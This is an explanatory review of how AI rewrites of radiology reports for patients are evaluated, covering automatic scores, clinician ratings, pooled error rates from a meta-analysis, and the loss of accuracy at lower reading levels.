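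A second BERT classifier, trained to separate normal from abnormal sentences, gives a rough check on fidelity. If its accuracy falls after rewriting, some sentences have probably changed from normal to abnormal or the reverse, so a smaller drop is better. The classifier can't detect when a rewrite replaces one disease with another, because both are abnormal.

Label match is a finer check. For the chest sentences, CheXbert assigned disease labels to each source and its rewrite, and the score is the percentage of rewrites whose labels matched the source's. For the VA sentences, the team checked whether the source and rewrite belonged to the same cluster, out of the 14.

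The last score, for fluency, is the pseudo-log-likelihood. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, proposed it as a way to get a score for a whole sentence from models such as BERT, which learn by filling in missing words. The software hides one word (or piece of a word) at a time, asks the model how probable the hidden word is given all the others, and adds up the logarithms:

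PLL(sentence) = sum of log p(word t | all the other words)

Suppose the model gives the three words of "Lungs are clear" probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6. The score is −0.69 − 0.11 − 0.51, or −1.31. An unexpected word with a probability of 0.0001 would alone contribute −9.2. Scores closer to zero mean more predictable text. The formula does not include the source sentence, so it does not penalize a fluent rewrite for describing the wrong disease.

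The score is also inflated for rare words because BERT splits them into pieces, as Kauf and Ivanova (2023) showed in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*. "Souvenir", for example, becomes "so", "uven" and "ir", and any one piece is easy to guess when the other two are visible. Kauf and Ivanova recommend also hiding the later pieces of the word when scoring each piece. He et al. used the software that Salazar's team released, which scores each piece with the others visible. Long medical terms and fused words such as "diaphragmclerotic" could therefore score higher than they should.

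### Why label match misses a change in severity

Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) built CheXbert to turn chest X-ray reports into training data for image-reading software. It gives 13 of its 14 categories one of four values: positive, negative, uncertain or blank. The last category, "no finding", is either positive or blank. None of these values records whether a finding is small or large.

A rewrite that turns a small pleural effusion into a large one, or moves it to the other side, therefore keeps its positive label and gets a full score. Of the five points in the clinicians' rule, CheXbert covers the type of abnormality, in broad categories, and certainty, at three levels. It has no labels for severity or acuteness, and it captures the body part only when the category implies one. It also has no categories for lymph nodes or atherosclerosis, the subjects of two of the published chest examples.

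Li, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness in *ReEvalMed*. They had an AI model insert one error at a time into chest reports, had clinicians check the results, and scored each altered report against the original. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, CheXbert averaged 95.4 for reports with a clinically significant error in severity, such as changing a mildly enlarged heart to a severely enlarged one, and 94.6 for reports with harmless changes in severity. Reports with a finding in the wrong place averaged 99.9. Scores were lower, as they should be, for errors in negation (69.2) and uncertainty (60.3), which can change the label itself. Each average comes from only about ten pairs of reports, but the results follow directly from the design of the labels. *RadMatch* (2026) likewise criticizes concept-based scores in general for ignoring clinical significance.

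A good rewrite can also fail the label-match test. Smit and colleagues tested CheXbert on 687 reports that radiologists had labelled. Its average F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false labels, was 0.798, compared with 0.805 for a radiologist. Its scores ranged widely, from 0.940 for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) to 0.534 for "pleural other", a category for less common problems of the lung's lining. If CheXbert labels the source correctly but mislabels an equivalent rewrite, the labels differ although the meaning hasn't changed. This may be why clinicians passed 92.1% of the full system's chest rewrites while the labels matched in only 80.9%.

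### The scores beside the clinicians' verdicts

In this table, each cell gives the chest result and then the VA result. The unchanged source sentences are included for comparison.

| System | Drop in ambiguity (points) | Drop in normal/abnormal accuracy (points) | Label match (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged source | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 | −6.06 / −5.65 |
| Full system | 49.6 / 48.1 | 3.2 / 0.9 | 80.9 / 85.6 | −6.23 / −5.82 |
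| Dictionary | 34.3 / 49.5 | 0.1 / 0.7 | 78.2 / 88.5 | −6.86 / −6.11 |
| DEPEN | 50.0 / 35.3 | 5.2 / 4.7 | 67.6 / 83.8 | −6.53 / −6.10 |
| PPLM | 38.6 / 27.0 | 11.5 / 14.6 | 64.3 / 58.2 | −6.89 / −6.15 |
| Style Transformer | 50.1 / 31.1 | 5.1 / 23.5 | 62.9 / 35.1 | −6.45 / −7.28 |

The paper prints the dictionary's VA fluency as +6.109, but the logarithm of a probability can't be positive, so a minus sign must be missing. Leaving the text unchanged beats every system on three of the four scores, which confirms that none of the scores is useful unless somebody also measures whether the text became clearer.

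Label match agreed best with the clinicians. On the chest sentences, it ranks the five systems in the same order as the clinicians' fidelity verdicts, from the full system down to Style Transformer, so Kendall's tau is 1. On the VA sentences, it reverses one of the ten pairs by ranking the full system above DEPEN, so tau is 0.8. The full system was trained on the same clusters that the score uses, which may have helped it keep rewrites in the right cluster without keeping the details that clinicians check. The chest experiment has the same circularity, since CheXbert's labels were used for both training and scoring, but there the clinicians also preferred the full system.

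On the chest dataset, the ambiguity scores of Style Transformer, DEPEN and the full system lie within half a point of one another. Clinicians, however, found 79.2% of the full system's rewrites clear, compared with 60.9% for Style Transformer and 57.1% for DEPEN. This may be because the scoring classifier learned from sentences written by radiologists. Garbled text may lack the words it associates with ambiguity, and so count as clear. DEPEN and the full system have a further advantage because they use another BERT classifier, trained to detect ambiguity, to choose which words to mask. They therefore remove the kind of words that the scoring classifier associates with ambiguity, even if the sentence becomes no clearer to a person. On both datasets, tau between this score and the clinicians' clarity verdicts is 0.6.

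DEPEN and Style Transformer have almost identical normal/abnormal scores for their chest rewrites, with drops of 5.2 and 5.1 points. But clinicians passed 79.5% of DEPEN's rewrites on fidelity and 52.6% of Style Transformer's. In *MedEval*, He and colleagues later used the score on ChatGPT's chest rewrites and got a drop of −3 points, meaning that the classifier was more accurate on the rewrites than on the sources. Since a rewrite can't be more faithful to the source than the source itself, the score doesn't measure fidelity alone. It also improves when a rewrite is easier to classify.

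The fluency score agrees least with the fidelity verdicts, with a tau of 0.2 for the chest sentences and 0.4 for the VA sentences. Style Transformer scores higher than the dictionary for fluency on the chest sentences, although clinicians passed only 52.6% of its rewrites, compared with 90.8% of the dictionary's. The examples suggest this happens because a natural sentence can have a false meaning, as in "Lymph nodes are clear", and because an odd substitution lowers the dictionary's fluency even when a reviewer can still recognise the finding. The clinicians did not rate fluency separately, and the score might agree better with such a rating.

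### What five systems can prove

On the chest dataset, label match ranked the five systems in the same order as the clinicians did. Five systems can be arranged in 120 orders, so a score unrelated to fidelity would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching exactly. But four scores were compared on two datasets, and the chance that at least one of those eight comparisons would match perfectly by luck is about 6%. The match also depends on a small difference. Clinicians put the full system only 1.3 points above the dictionary on chest fidelity, and a few different verdicts would have reversed their order.

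*On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) recommends calculating Pearson's r for system averages only with at least five systems that take varied approaches. The experiment has five, but three are versions of one design. For chest label match and clinicians' fidelity ratings, r works out at 0.93, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to almost 1. Wide intervals are common in this kind of research. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports one from −0.09 to 0.84 for a popular word-overlap score.

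On the VA sentences r is even higher, 0.97, despite the reversed pair. Style Transformer and PPLM were so much worse than the others that any score that detects very bad rewriting would produce a high r. The experiment is therefore good evidence that label match can distinguish a bad system from a decent one, but weak evidence that it can show which of two good systems is better, which is what a hospital would need to know today.

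The averages also don't show whether label match fails the same sentences that clinicians do. For the full system, the labels changed in 19.1% of the chest rewrites, but clinicians failed only 7.9%. If the reviewers saw a typical sample, more than half of the rewrites with changed labels were acceptable, even if they included every rewrite that clinicians failed. For Style Transformer, the labels changed in 37.1% of rewrites and clinicians failed 47.4%, so at least a fifth of its failures had matching labels and would have passed the automatic check.

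## Whole reports rewritten by chatbots and rated by clinicians

After OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, anyone could paste in a whole medical report and ask for a plain version. ChatGPT needed only a one-line request, while the San Diego system had handled one sentence at a time and needed a doctor's label for each. Most researchers who tested chatbots asked clinicians to rate each rewrite from 1 to 5, instead of applying the pass/fail rule that He and colleagues had used.

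### Forty-five rewrites of three reports

Radiologists in Munich began testing ChatGPT within three weeks of its release. Jeblick, Schachtner and colleagues described the test in *ChatGPT Makes Medicine Easy to Swallow* (2022), and a journal version followed in 2023. A radiologist on the team wrote three fictional reports: an MRI of an injured knee, a follow-up MRI of a patient with a brain tumour, and a follow-up CT scan of a patient whose cancer had spread. The team pasted each report into ChatGPT 15 times with the request "Explain this medical report to a child using simple language". They started a new chat each time because the answers varied.

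Fifteen radiologists then each received the three source reports and one rewrite of each. Each of the 45 rewrites had only one reviewer, so the study can't show whether two radiologists would have agreed.

The reviewers rated how much they agreed with each statement on a Likert scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 5 ("strongly disagree"). A low score is therefore good in the first two rows of the table, and a high score is good in the last.

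| Statement (mean score) | Knee MRI | Head MRI | Cancer CT | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rewrite is factually correct | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| It includes the relevant medical information | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| It leads patients to wrong conclusions that might harm them | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.5 |

These scores are decent, but when asked to point out specific errors, the radiologists highlighted incorrect passages in 23 of the 45 rewrites (51%). They also listed missing information for 10 (22%) and potentially harmful conclusions for 16 (36%).

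The same reviewers rated factual correctness and highlighted errors. They chose "neutral" or "disagree" only ten times, so they accepted 35 rewrites as correct. They highlighted errors in 23 rewrites, so at least 13 had a reviewer who agreed that the text was factually correct but also marked part of it as wrong. A radiologist who has to give one score to a page of text may well answer "agree" if nineteen sentences are right and one is wrong. A good score therefore doesn't mean that the reviewer found no errors.

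### What the radiologists marked as wrong

The table shows some of the passages that reviewers criticised.

| Source report | Rewrite | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "DD distant GBM manifestation" | The mass is "a type of cancer called a glioblastoma" | Certainty shift |
| A brain mass, now up to 22 mm, that has almost doubled in size | A "small, abnormal growth" that has got bigger | Severity shift |
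| "Thyroid struma" (an enlarged thyroid) | "infection in their thyroid gland" | Misread term |
| A growing mass in the brain | "brain does not seem to be damaged" | Hallucination |
| Cancer deposits in the lungs | "no evidence of the cancer spreading to other parts of the body" | Contradicts the source |
| Retroperitoneal lymph nodes, deep in the abdomen | Lymph nodes "in the person's back" | Wrong location |

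The first error comes from the abbreviation "DD", for differential diagnosis, which means the conditions that could explain a finding. The radiologist had named glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, as one possibility, but several rewrites gave it as the diagnosis. A reviewer noted that the mass could also be radionecrosis, damage left by radiotherapy. Another reviewer worried that the location error, though it looks minor, might lead the patient to start looking for cancer spots on their back.

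Some of the criticisms are debatable. Reviewers counted as harmful one rewrite's statement that certain lymph nodes "might have cancer". The source report found no evidence of new cancer in the nodes, but it also called them prominent and advised checking them again, which is usually done in a cancer patient because the nodes might contain cancer. The rewrite arguably stated a concern that the radiologist had only implied.

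ChatGPT's errors also varied from one attempt to the next. It described the enlarged thyroid as an infection in one rewrite, as an "extra thyroid gland" in another, and correctly as a little bigger than usual in a third. A hospital that checked one good rewrite would therefore have learned little about the next rewrite of the same report.

Omissions were harder to catch. Reviewers noticed that one rewrite left out the shrinking of the solid parts of the lung deposits, a sign that treatment was working. But all 15 radiologists agreed or strongly agreed that the knee rewrite they rated included the relevant information, and the texts give reason to doubt this. The source's conclusion lists an "infraction", or incomplete fracture, at the top of the shin bone. The first three knee rewrites in the preprint's appendix mention swelling in that bone or, vaguely, "damage to the bone", but none mentions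 a crack. Two of them also move the cartilage damage from the thigh bone to the shin bone. Leaving out the crack matters because a patient with a cracked shin bone may need to keep weight off the leg.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. It tested one early chatbot on three invented reports, and asking it to write for a child probably encouraged vague words such as "spots" for cancer deposits. But its design, in which a few clinicians rated chatbot text on a five-point scale, became standard.

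### Four averages from 38 studies

By November 2025, Alabed and colleagues could combine 38 similar studies, covering 12,922 simplified reports, 121 clinicians and 387 lay people.

The headline total needs careful reading, as it is the sum of the report counts that Alabed and colleagues list for each study. They list three reports for the Munich study, although its radiologists rated 45 rewrites. Almost half of the total, 6,174, comes from one study with two clinicians. Another 1,166 come from three studies for which the review lists no human assessors.

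The clinicians' pooled ratings are below. The scale runs from 1 to 5, and higher is better throughout.

| Quality rated | Mean | 95% confidence interval | Studies | Reports | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.45 | 4.27–4.63 | 27 | 11,400 | 108 |
| Completeness | 4.53 | 4.30–4.76 | 14 | 1,113 | 68 |
| Fitness to release to patients | 3.93 | 3.10–4.77 | 3 | 165 | 16 |
| No potential for harm | 3.79 | 3.10–4.51 | 6 | 122 | 42 |

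Clinicians rated the texts as accurate and complete but were hesitant to give them to patients, though part of this gap may be due to sampling. Only three studies asked about release and six about harm, so these averages come from different reports and mostly different people. Both intervals are wide enough to include 4.45, the average for accuracy.

The Munich study suggests that the gap is not only an accident, because the same radiologists answered all the questions about the same texts. With its first two scores reversed so that 5 is always best, the rewrites got 3.8 for correctness, 4.2 for completeness and 3.5 for absence of harm, which was again the lowest score.

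The questions also measure different things. An accuracy rating covers the whole text, but a single bad sentence can cause harm. Even an accurate sentence can do so. "The cancer has spread to your liver" may be a faithful rewrite, but few doctors would want a patient to read it alone on a Friday night. Alabed and colleagues attribute the lower scores to worries about errors, oversimplification and the anxiety of patients who read results without context. Clinicians who approve a text for release also take on some responsibility for what follows, unlike those who only rate its accuracy.

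In *Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports*, Tasneem, van der Pol and colleagues (2026) had two radiology fellows judge 500 summaries that five AI models had written from 100 reports. On average, the fellows marked 98% of GPT-4's summaries as accurate, the highest of the five models, but both felt comfortable giving the summary to a patient unsupervised in only 18% of cases. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, the figures were 95% and 71%.

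Length may explain much of this difference, since a summary can be accurate but too padded to send out. GPT-4's summaries averaged 1,465 characters and Gemini's 568, and one of the fellows typically agreed that GPT-4's contained extraneous information.

The 18% also depends heavily on one person. For GPT-4's summaries, one fellow's median answer on unsupervised release was 5 ("strongly agree") and the other's was 3 ("neutral"). Their intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement, was slightly below zero, so one fellow's score for a summary didn't help predict the other's.

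### What an average rating hides

Suppose clinicians rate 100 rewrites. They give 95 of them a 5, and the other five, which are dangerous, a 1. The mean is

(95 × 5 + 5 × 1) / 100 = 4.80

Now suppose that they rate another system's 100 rewrites and give 80 of them a 5 and 20 of them a 4, because the wording is a little clumsy. The mean is

(80 × 5 + 20 × 4) / 100 = 4.80

The two systems have the same average score, but only the first endangers patients, one in twenty of them. Both medians are 5. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is 0.87 for the first system and 0.40 for the second, but the simplest way to show this difference in safety is to report how many rewrites got the lowest scores and why.

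In *Patient-Readable Radiology Report Summaries Generated via Large Language Model* (Sterling, Brann and colleagues, 2024), eight physicians reviewed 1,982 AI-written summaries. They rated 80.6% "very good" and 2.6% "poor" or "very poor", and the mean score, calculated from the full distribution, is 4.69. In a separate judgment, they found 15 summaries unsafe, a number that can't be inferred from the mean score.

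Averaging also treats the steps on the scale as equal. A drop from 5 to 4 may reflect an awkward phrase, and a drop from 2 to 1 may reflect a missed cancer, but both lower the mean by the same amount. The pooled accuracy score of 4.45 is an average over sentences, reports, raters, AI models and studies.

### Why 353 errors in 7,774 reports became 7.2%

Error rates avoid some of these problems because they count bad rewrites. Alabed and colleagues estimated that 7.2% of reports contained an error, including inaccurate, missing or invented information, with a confidence interval from 5.1% to 10.0%. However, clinicians in the 13 studies behind this estimate found errors in 353 of 7,774 reports, which is only 4.5%.

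Neither figure is a mistake. The simple division counts every report equally, so the largest studies dominate. The review used a random effects model, which assumes that the true error rate differs from study to study and estimates the average of those rates. The weight of a study is

weight = 1 / (v + τ²)

where v is the study's own statistical uncertainty and τ² (tau squared) is the variation between studies. A large study has a tiny v. If τ² is large, however, it swamps v, and all studies end up with similar weights.

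In an invented example, clinicians find errors in 180 of 6,000 rewrites (3%) in one study and 12 of 100 (12%) in another. Adding the counts gives 192 of 6,100, or 3.1%. Statisticians usually pool such rates as log-odds, the logarithm of the number of rewrites with errors divided by the number without. On that scale, v is about 0.006 for the large study and 0.095 for the small one. With a τ² of 0.5, the large study gets 54% of the weight and the small one 46%, although the large study has sixty times as many rewrites. The pooled rate is 5.8%.

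The pooled error rate (7.2%) is higher than the simple rate (4.5%) because the smaller studies tended to find more errors. Perhaps their reviewers read more closely, or their reports were harder. The simple rate covers only the rewrites that researchers happened to test, while the pooled rate is an estimate for a typical study. A hospital's own rate could differ from both.

### The two studies behind the 0.9%

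Alabed and colleagues give a clinically significant error rate of 0.9%, or 38 of 4,037 reports, from two studies. Their main text doesn't name the studies, but they can be identified because their counts add up to exactly these totals. Sterling and colleagues reported 15 unsafe summaries out of 1,982, and Park, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *Patient-centered radiology reports with generative artificial intelligence*, reported 23 clinically significant hallucinations in 2,055 texts.

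Park and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write three texts for each of 685 spine MRI reports from a hospital in Seoul: a summary, a patient-friendly version and a recommendation for the next step. Two radiologists looked for hallucinations, defined as inserted text that was unrelated to the context or created a new medical condition. In 14 cases the hallucination appeared only in the patient-friendly version, and in nine it appeared in all three texts.

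All 23 cases therefore affected patient-friendly versions, the text that a patient would read. There were only 685 of these, so the rate is 3.4%, three times the 1.1% that the study reports. If the review had counted only the patient-friendly versions, its combined rate would have been 1.4% instead of 0.9%.

In one example, GPT-3.5 called an MRI scan an "X-ray/CT", which would hardly change anyone's treatment. More alarmingly, it expanded "HLD" (herniated lumbar disc) into "high-grade dysplasia", a term for abnormal cells that may turn into cancer. The radiologists put another 152 texts (7.4%) in a category called "potentially harmful expressions", though it includes wording that seems harmless, such as "dye" for "contrast". The definition of a hallucination excludes omissions, so a patient-friendly version that left out a tumour would not have counted among the 23.

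The physicians in Sterling and colleagues' study instead judged whether each summary was safe, using criteria set in advance. Vital, a company that sells hospitals software for explaining health records to patients, announced the study as its own (Vital, 2024), and one of its founders co-wrote it. The company had an interest in a low count, though that doesn't make the count wrong.

Other definitions give very different rates. In *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models*, Proff, Salam and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists check rewrites of 60 invented German reports for critical errors, such as a wrong diagnosis or an explanation that pointed to a different or worse disease.

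| Study | What the reviewers counted | Share of rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Jeblick and colleagues | Any harmful conclusion that a patient might draw | 36% |
| Proff and colleagues | Misdiagnosis, or an explanation that suggests a different or worse disease | 10% (Mixtral), 8.3% (Llama 3), 0% (GPT-4o) |
| Park and colleagues | Inserted text that is unrelated or creates a new condition | 3.4% of patient-friendly versions |
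| Sterling and colleagues | An "unsafe" verdict | 0.8% |

The models and reports also differ, so the definitions can't explain the whole range. But a radiologist asked to list every harmful conclusion a patient might draw will report more cases than one asked whether a text is safe. The 0% for GPT-4o is also uncertain, because with 60 rewrites, a true error rate of nearly 5% would still produce no errors about one time in twenty.

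*Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT* describes problems that a count of hallucinations alone would miss. Four neuroradiologists each reviewed 30 summaries and found no hallucinations. But in 18% of their 120 responses they judged that a summary underemphasised findings, and in 12% that it overemphasised them. In 10% they saw a risk that the patient would misinterpret the result.

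### Different studies, visible AI text and old models

Alabed and colleagues describe the variation between studies (heterogeneity) as very high. The studies covered different scans, diseases, languages and AI models, and their raters had different experience and used different scales. The review couldn't adjust for all these differences. The narrow interval around the average accuracy score, 4.27 to 4.63, therefore shows how precisely the review estimated that average, not the range in which a new study's score is likely to fall.

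Accuracy ratings differed clearly by AI model, averaging 4.09 in studies of GPT-3.5 and 4.77 in studies of GPT-4, so the overall average of 4.45 doesn't represent either model well. Radiologists and other clinicians gave similar accuracy ratings, 4.51 and 4.41 respectively.

Raters can also usually tell which text an AI wrote. In the Munich study, they learned this from the questionnaire. Even without a label, they can tell from the style and length. In Proff and colleagues' study, the source reports averaged 56 words and GPT-4o's rewrites averaged 269. A rater who distrusts AI may mark such texts down, and one who is impressed by it may be generous. Researchers can at least hide which model wrote which rewrite, as Tasneem and colleagues did. They could also mix in plain versions written by doctors, so that raters can't assume a simply written text came from an AI.

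The evidence also comes mostly from older models. OpenAI's GPT models appear in 35 of the 38 studies, most often GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Both studies behind the 0.9% figure used GPT-3.5. Very few studies tested reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The largest that did, the study with 6,174 reports, used OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Given the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, current models probably make fewer errors than these figures suggest. But the doubts about definitions and averages would apply equally to a study of the newest model.

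### What patients think they understand

In the ten studies in which lay people rated both versions, they scored the rewrites 2.00 points higher for understandability on the five-point scale. Across all the studies with lay ratings, the original reports averaged 2.16 and the rewrites 4.04. Alabed and colleagues call this an 87% improvement, but the gain of about two points is the meaningful result, because the percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the same five answers ran from 0 to 4, the averages would be 1.16 and 3.04, and the improvement would be 162%.

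Patients still prefer the AI version when they don't know the source of the text. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, 61 patients read an unlabeled original report and AI summary in random order. They found the summaries easier to understand, by 1.2 points for simple cases and 1.6 for complex ones. However, patients don't necessarily trust the plain version more. In the one study in the review that measured trust, 32 patients rated their trust in the rewrites at 4.09 and in the radiologists' reports at 4.48.

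These ratings measure whether people feel that they understand, not whether they actually do. Someone who reads "brain does not seem to be damaged" will find it clear but will be misinformed about their own brain. Alabed and colleagues recommend testing comprehension with questions about the report. The participants also tended to be younger and better educated than patients in general, and *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability* (2026), which included 800 patients, linked higher education to better comprehension.

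A survey by researchers in San Francisco, described in RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports*, found that simplified reports also reduced anxiety. That is welcome if the rewrite is accurate, but one that turns a growing tumour into a "small" growth may reassure a patient who should call their doctor.

Lay readers' ratings are also a poor guide to which model is safe. In a study by Proff and colleagues, 21 lay readers rated GPT-4o's rewrites 4.4 for understandability and Llama 3's 4.3, a difference that could be due to chance. The study's radiologists found potentially harmful errors in five of Llama 3's 60 rewrites and in none of GPT-4o's.

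## Reading level, choice of model and loss of accuracy

The US National Institutes of Health advises writing for patients at a sixth- or seventh-grade level, roughly what a 12-year-old can read. Radiology reports are far harder to read. *The ethics of simplification* (Lee, Song et al., 2025) tested how far software can simplify them before they lose meaning, using versions of each report rewritten at 17 reading levels, from first grade to university.

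### Seventeen versions of each report

The team took 500 CT and MRI reports from a hospital in Seoul and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with the one-line prompt "Transform this radiology report to reading grade level", followed by a number from 1 to 17. They chose "transform" because they feared that "simplify" would lead the model to drop details.

Ten radiologists then checked the rewrites of 100 reports, each taking ten they had written themselves. They gave each rewrite up to five points each for meaning, word choice and grammar. Radiologists know best what their own reports were meant to convey, but they may also read a vague sentence as correct because they already know what it should say. Only one radiologist rated each rewrite, as in the Munich study of ChatGPT, but when the radiologists rated the rewrites again two months later, their scores were close to their first ones.

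The team measured reading level with the average of four formulas. The best known, Flesch–Kincaid, is

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

The formula measures only length, so a text gets a lower grade when short words replace long ones or when difficult facts are left out. The source reports had a median grade of 13.3 on the average of the four formulas, about the first year of university.

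### Where the scores fell

Lee and colleagues counted a rewrite as accurate if it scored at least 13 of the 15 points. At grade 13, 97% of the rewrites passed. As the reading level fell, the first statistically significant drop came at grade 10, where 89% passed. The team therefore named grade 11 as the lowest level at which current AI tools keep reports accurate.

That limit depends heavily on the pass mark. A rewrite with three points for meaning still passes if its wording and grammar are perfect. The pass mark was also the median score of all the rewrites from grade 1 to grade 13, so it depends partly on how bad the versions for six-year-olds were. Without a pass mark, scores were already significantly lower at grade 12. On one of the five-point scales, apparently the one for meaning, at least a quarter of the grade 12 rewrites got three points or fewer, while at least three quarters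 of the grade 13 rewrites got all five. Accuracy seems to decline gradually from grade 12 down, and grade 11 is just the last level before the team's test could detect the drop.

Full marks don't guarantee that a rewrite keeps the report's meaning either. In one published example, the source report describes a patient with a broken neck whose top two vertebrae had partly slipped out of line. The grade 13 rewrite, which scored 15 out of 15, calls this a "minor misalignment", but the source doesn't say that it was minor. The wording may have been an attempt to explain that the slip was partial, but it plays down an injury next to the spinal cord.

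### The errors at grade 7

The team also looked for errors in the grade 7 rewrites that could change the patient's follow-up, treatment or other care, and found them in 20 of 100. All 20 were among the 32 rewrites that scored below the pass mark of 13. The team didn't count these errors in the grade 11 or grade 13 versions, so it is hard to say how much of the 20% comes from the low reading level.

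The team sorted the errors into three kinds, and some rewrites had more than one.

| Cause | Rewrites | Source report | Grade 7 rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate generalisation: a broader term distorts the meaning | 8 | Compression of the "spinal cord" | "nerves" are being pressed |
| Omission: crucial information is missing | 7 | A liver lesion that may be a metastasis | A "new bump" |
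| Incorrect conversion: the meaning changes entirely | 7 | A slipped vertebra in the lower back | A slipped "neck bone" |

The generalisation matters because pressure on the spinal cord can lead to paralysis and may need surgery, whereas a pinched nerve often recovers without it. The team also lists "transient ischemic attack" becoming "stroke" as a generalisation, though "severity shift" would be a better name because the symptoms of a transient attack pass, while a stroke can disable someone for life. In another case, the AI described brain metastases that had bled as harmless spots of bleeding.

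In the liver case, the radiologist found a new 2.7 cm lesion and recommended an MRI or ultrasound scan to tell whether it was a metastasis (cancer that had spread from elsewhere). The rewrite says "There's a new bump in part 3 of your liver" and "the doctor needs more pictures to see what it is." It keeps the recommendation but omits that the lesion might be cancer, so a patient might well skip the scan.

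The model could have mentioned cancer and stayed well below the grade 7 reading level that the team had asked for. The two sentences have 20 words and 23 syllables, which puts them at about grade 2 on the Flesch–Kincaid formula. A more faithful version could be: "There is a new spot in your liver, about an inch wide. It may be cancer that has spread there, or it may be something else. You need an MRI or ultrasound scan to find out." This version is at about grade 3.5.

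### The similarity score beside the radiologists

Lee and colleagues also scored the rewrites with PubMed-BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts using a language model trained on 14 million medical abstracts. By this measure, the share of accurate rewrites also first dropped significantly at grade 10, which seemed to confirm the radiologists' result.

But the score failed 32% of the grade 10 rewrites, while the radiologists failed 11%. Its pass mark was again a median, this time of its own values for grades 1 to 13, so about half of those rewrites had to fail regardless of their accuracy. The score also peaked at grade 13 and fell for harder versions, although the radiologists found no loss of accuracy in them. The source reports are at grade 13, so the score probably depends on how closely a rewrite matches the source in style as well as in content. The team compared the two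 methods by grade, not by individual report, so it is unclear whether the score fails the same rewrites that radiologists do.

### Is grade 11 really the limit?

Other models and prompts have done better at lower reading levels. In *Assessing the ability of large language models to simplify lumbar spine imaging*, Khazanchi, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an earlier version of GPT-4 to simplify 93 MRI reports from patients about to have lower back surgery. Measured by the Flesch–Kincaid formula alone, the reading level fell from grade 11.5 to 8.5.

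The first results seem to support Lee's limit. A spine surgeon found major omissions in 35% of the rewrites and major inaccuracies in 6%. An omission or inaccuracy was major if it involved a compressed nerve, the place and severity of a narrowing, earlier surgery, or anything else that would affect decisions about care. One rewrite reduced a level-by-level account of the spine to "various degrees of narrowing". Another contained what the surgeon counted as a minor error: it described the back muscles as having lost some of their normal fat, when the radiologist had described the opposite, muscle wasting away and turning to fat.

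The team then added five error-free rewrites to the prompt as examples and ran the 57 weaker reports again. Major omissions fell from 58% to 7%, while the reading level rose only slightly, from 8.5 to 9.0. The new rewrites averaged 455 words instead of 381, which may explain much of the improvement, because it takes more words to say a difficult thing simply. In the broken-neck example from Seoul, the grade 7 version has 141 words and the grade 11 version has 200, so the model made the text easier partly by including less.

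The improvement may be somewhat exaggerated. The team picked those 57 reports because the surgeon had found fault with them, and a single reviewer could be more lenient the second time. The team also did not check whether the longer prompt made any of the 36 already good rewrites worse. Still, the number of reports with major omissions fell from 33 to four, which is too large a drop to dismiss.

In the study by Tasneem and colleagues, two radiology fellows judged summaries from five AI models. The study also gives the reading level of each model's summaries. If reading level decided accuracy, the last column of this table would rise steadily.

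| Model | Flesch–Kincaid grade | Marked accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.6 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.3 | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.1 | 93.5% |
| GPT-4 | 9.4 | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.8 | 96% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro's summaries were the easiest to read and almost as accurate as GPT-4's. Those from Meta's Llama 3.1 were slightly harder to read and much less accurate. Because the models had different prompts, the table doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompt.

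The wording of a prompt alone can greatly change the reading level of the output. Doshi, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *Development, optimization, and preliminary evaluation of a novel artificial intelligence tool*, tested 79 prompts on Davinci, an older OpenAI model, for a tool called Rads-Lit. In a pilot, "Explain at a 5th grade level" produced text at grade 12.1, while "Explain this radiology finding at a 5th grade level" produced text at grade 9.4. The final prompt described the model as a health literacy tool, and its output had a median grade of 6.2. Radiologists agreed that this output was free of inaccuracies in 85% of their ratings and disagreed in 8%. These percentages should be treated with some caution because the paper reports 300 ratings but describes three radiologists assessing 62 reports, which would give at most 186.

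So grade 11 is the limit for GPT-4 Turbo when it is given a single bare instruction and judged by one particular pass mark. Lee and colleagues call this a constraint of present technology and keep grade 7 as the goal. Their study remains valuable because, unlike the other teams, they changed only the requested grade. It shows that the same model loses more accuracy when asked for simpler text, but not that every model must.

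Lee's team recommends giving patients both a simple and a detailed version, and linking each sentence of the rewrite to its source. The links would help a reader spot an unsupported claim, but not a missing finding, because the rewrite would have no sentence about it to link. To catch omissions, the software would also have to mark the parts of the source that no sentence links to.

### Models that a hospital can run itself

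Privacy law prevents many hospitals from sending patients' reports to a company such as OpenAI. They can instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and run it on their own computers. Proff and colleagues compared two such models, Llama 3 and Mixtral, with GPT-4o on their 60 invented German reports. Besides critical errors, the study's two radiologists counted formal inaccuracies, which change neither the meaning of the disease nor its treatment.

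| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites with a critical error | 0 | 5 (8.3%) | 6 (10%) |
| Critical errors in total | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Formal inaccuracies | 1 | 2 | 4 |

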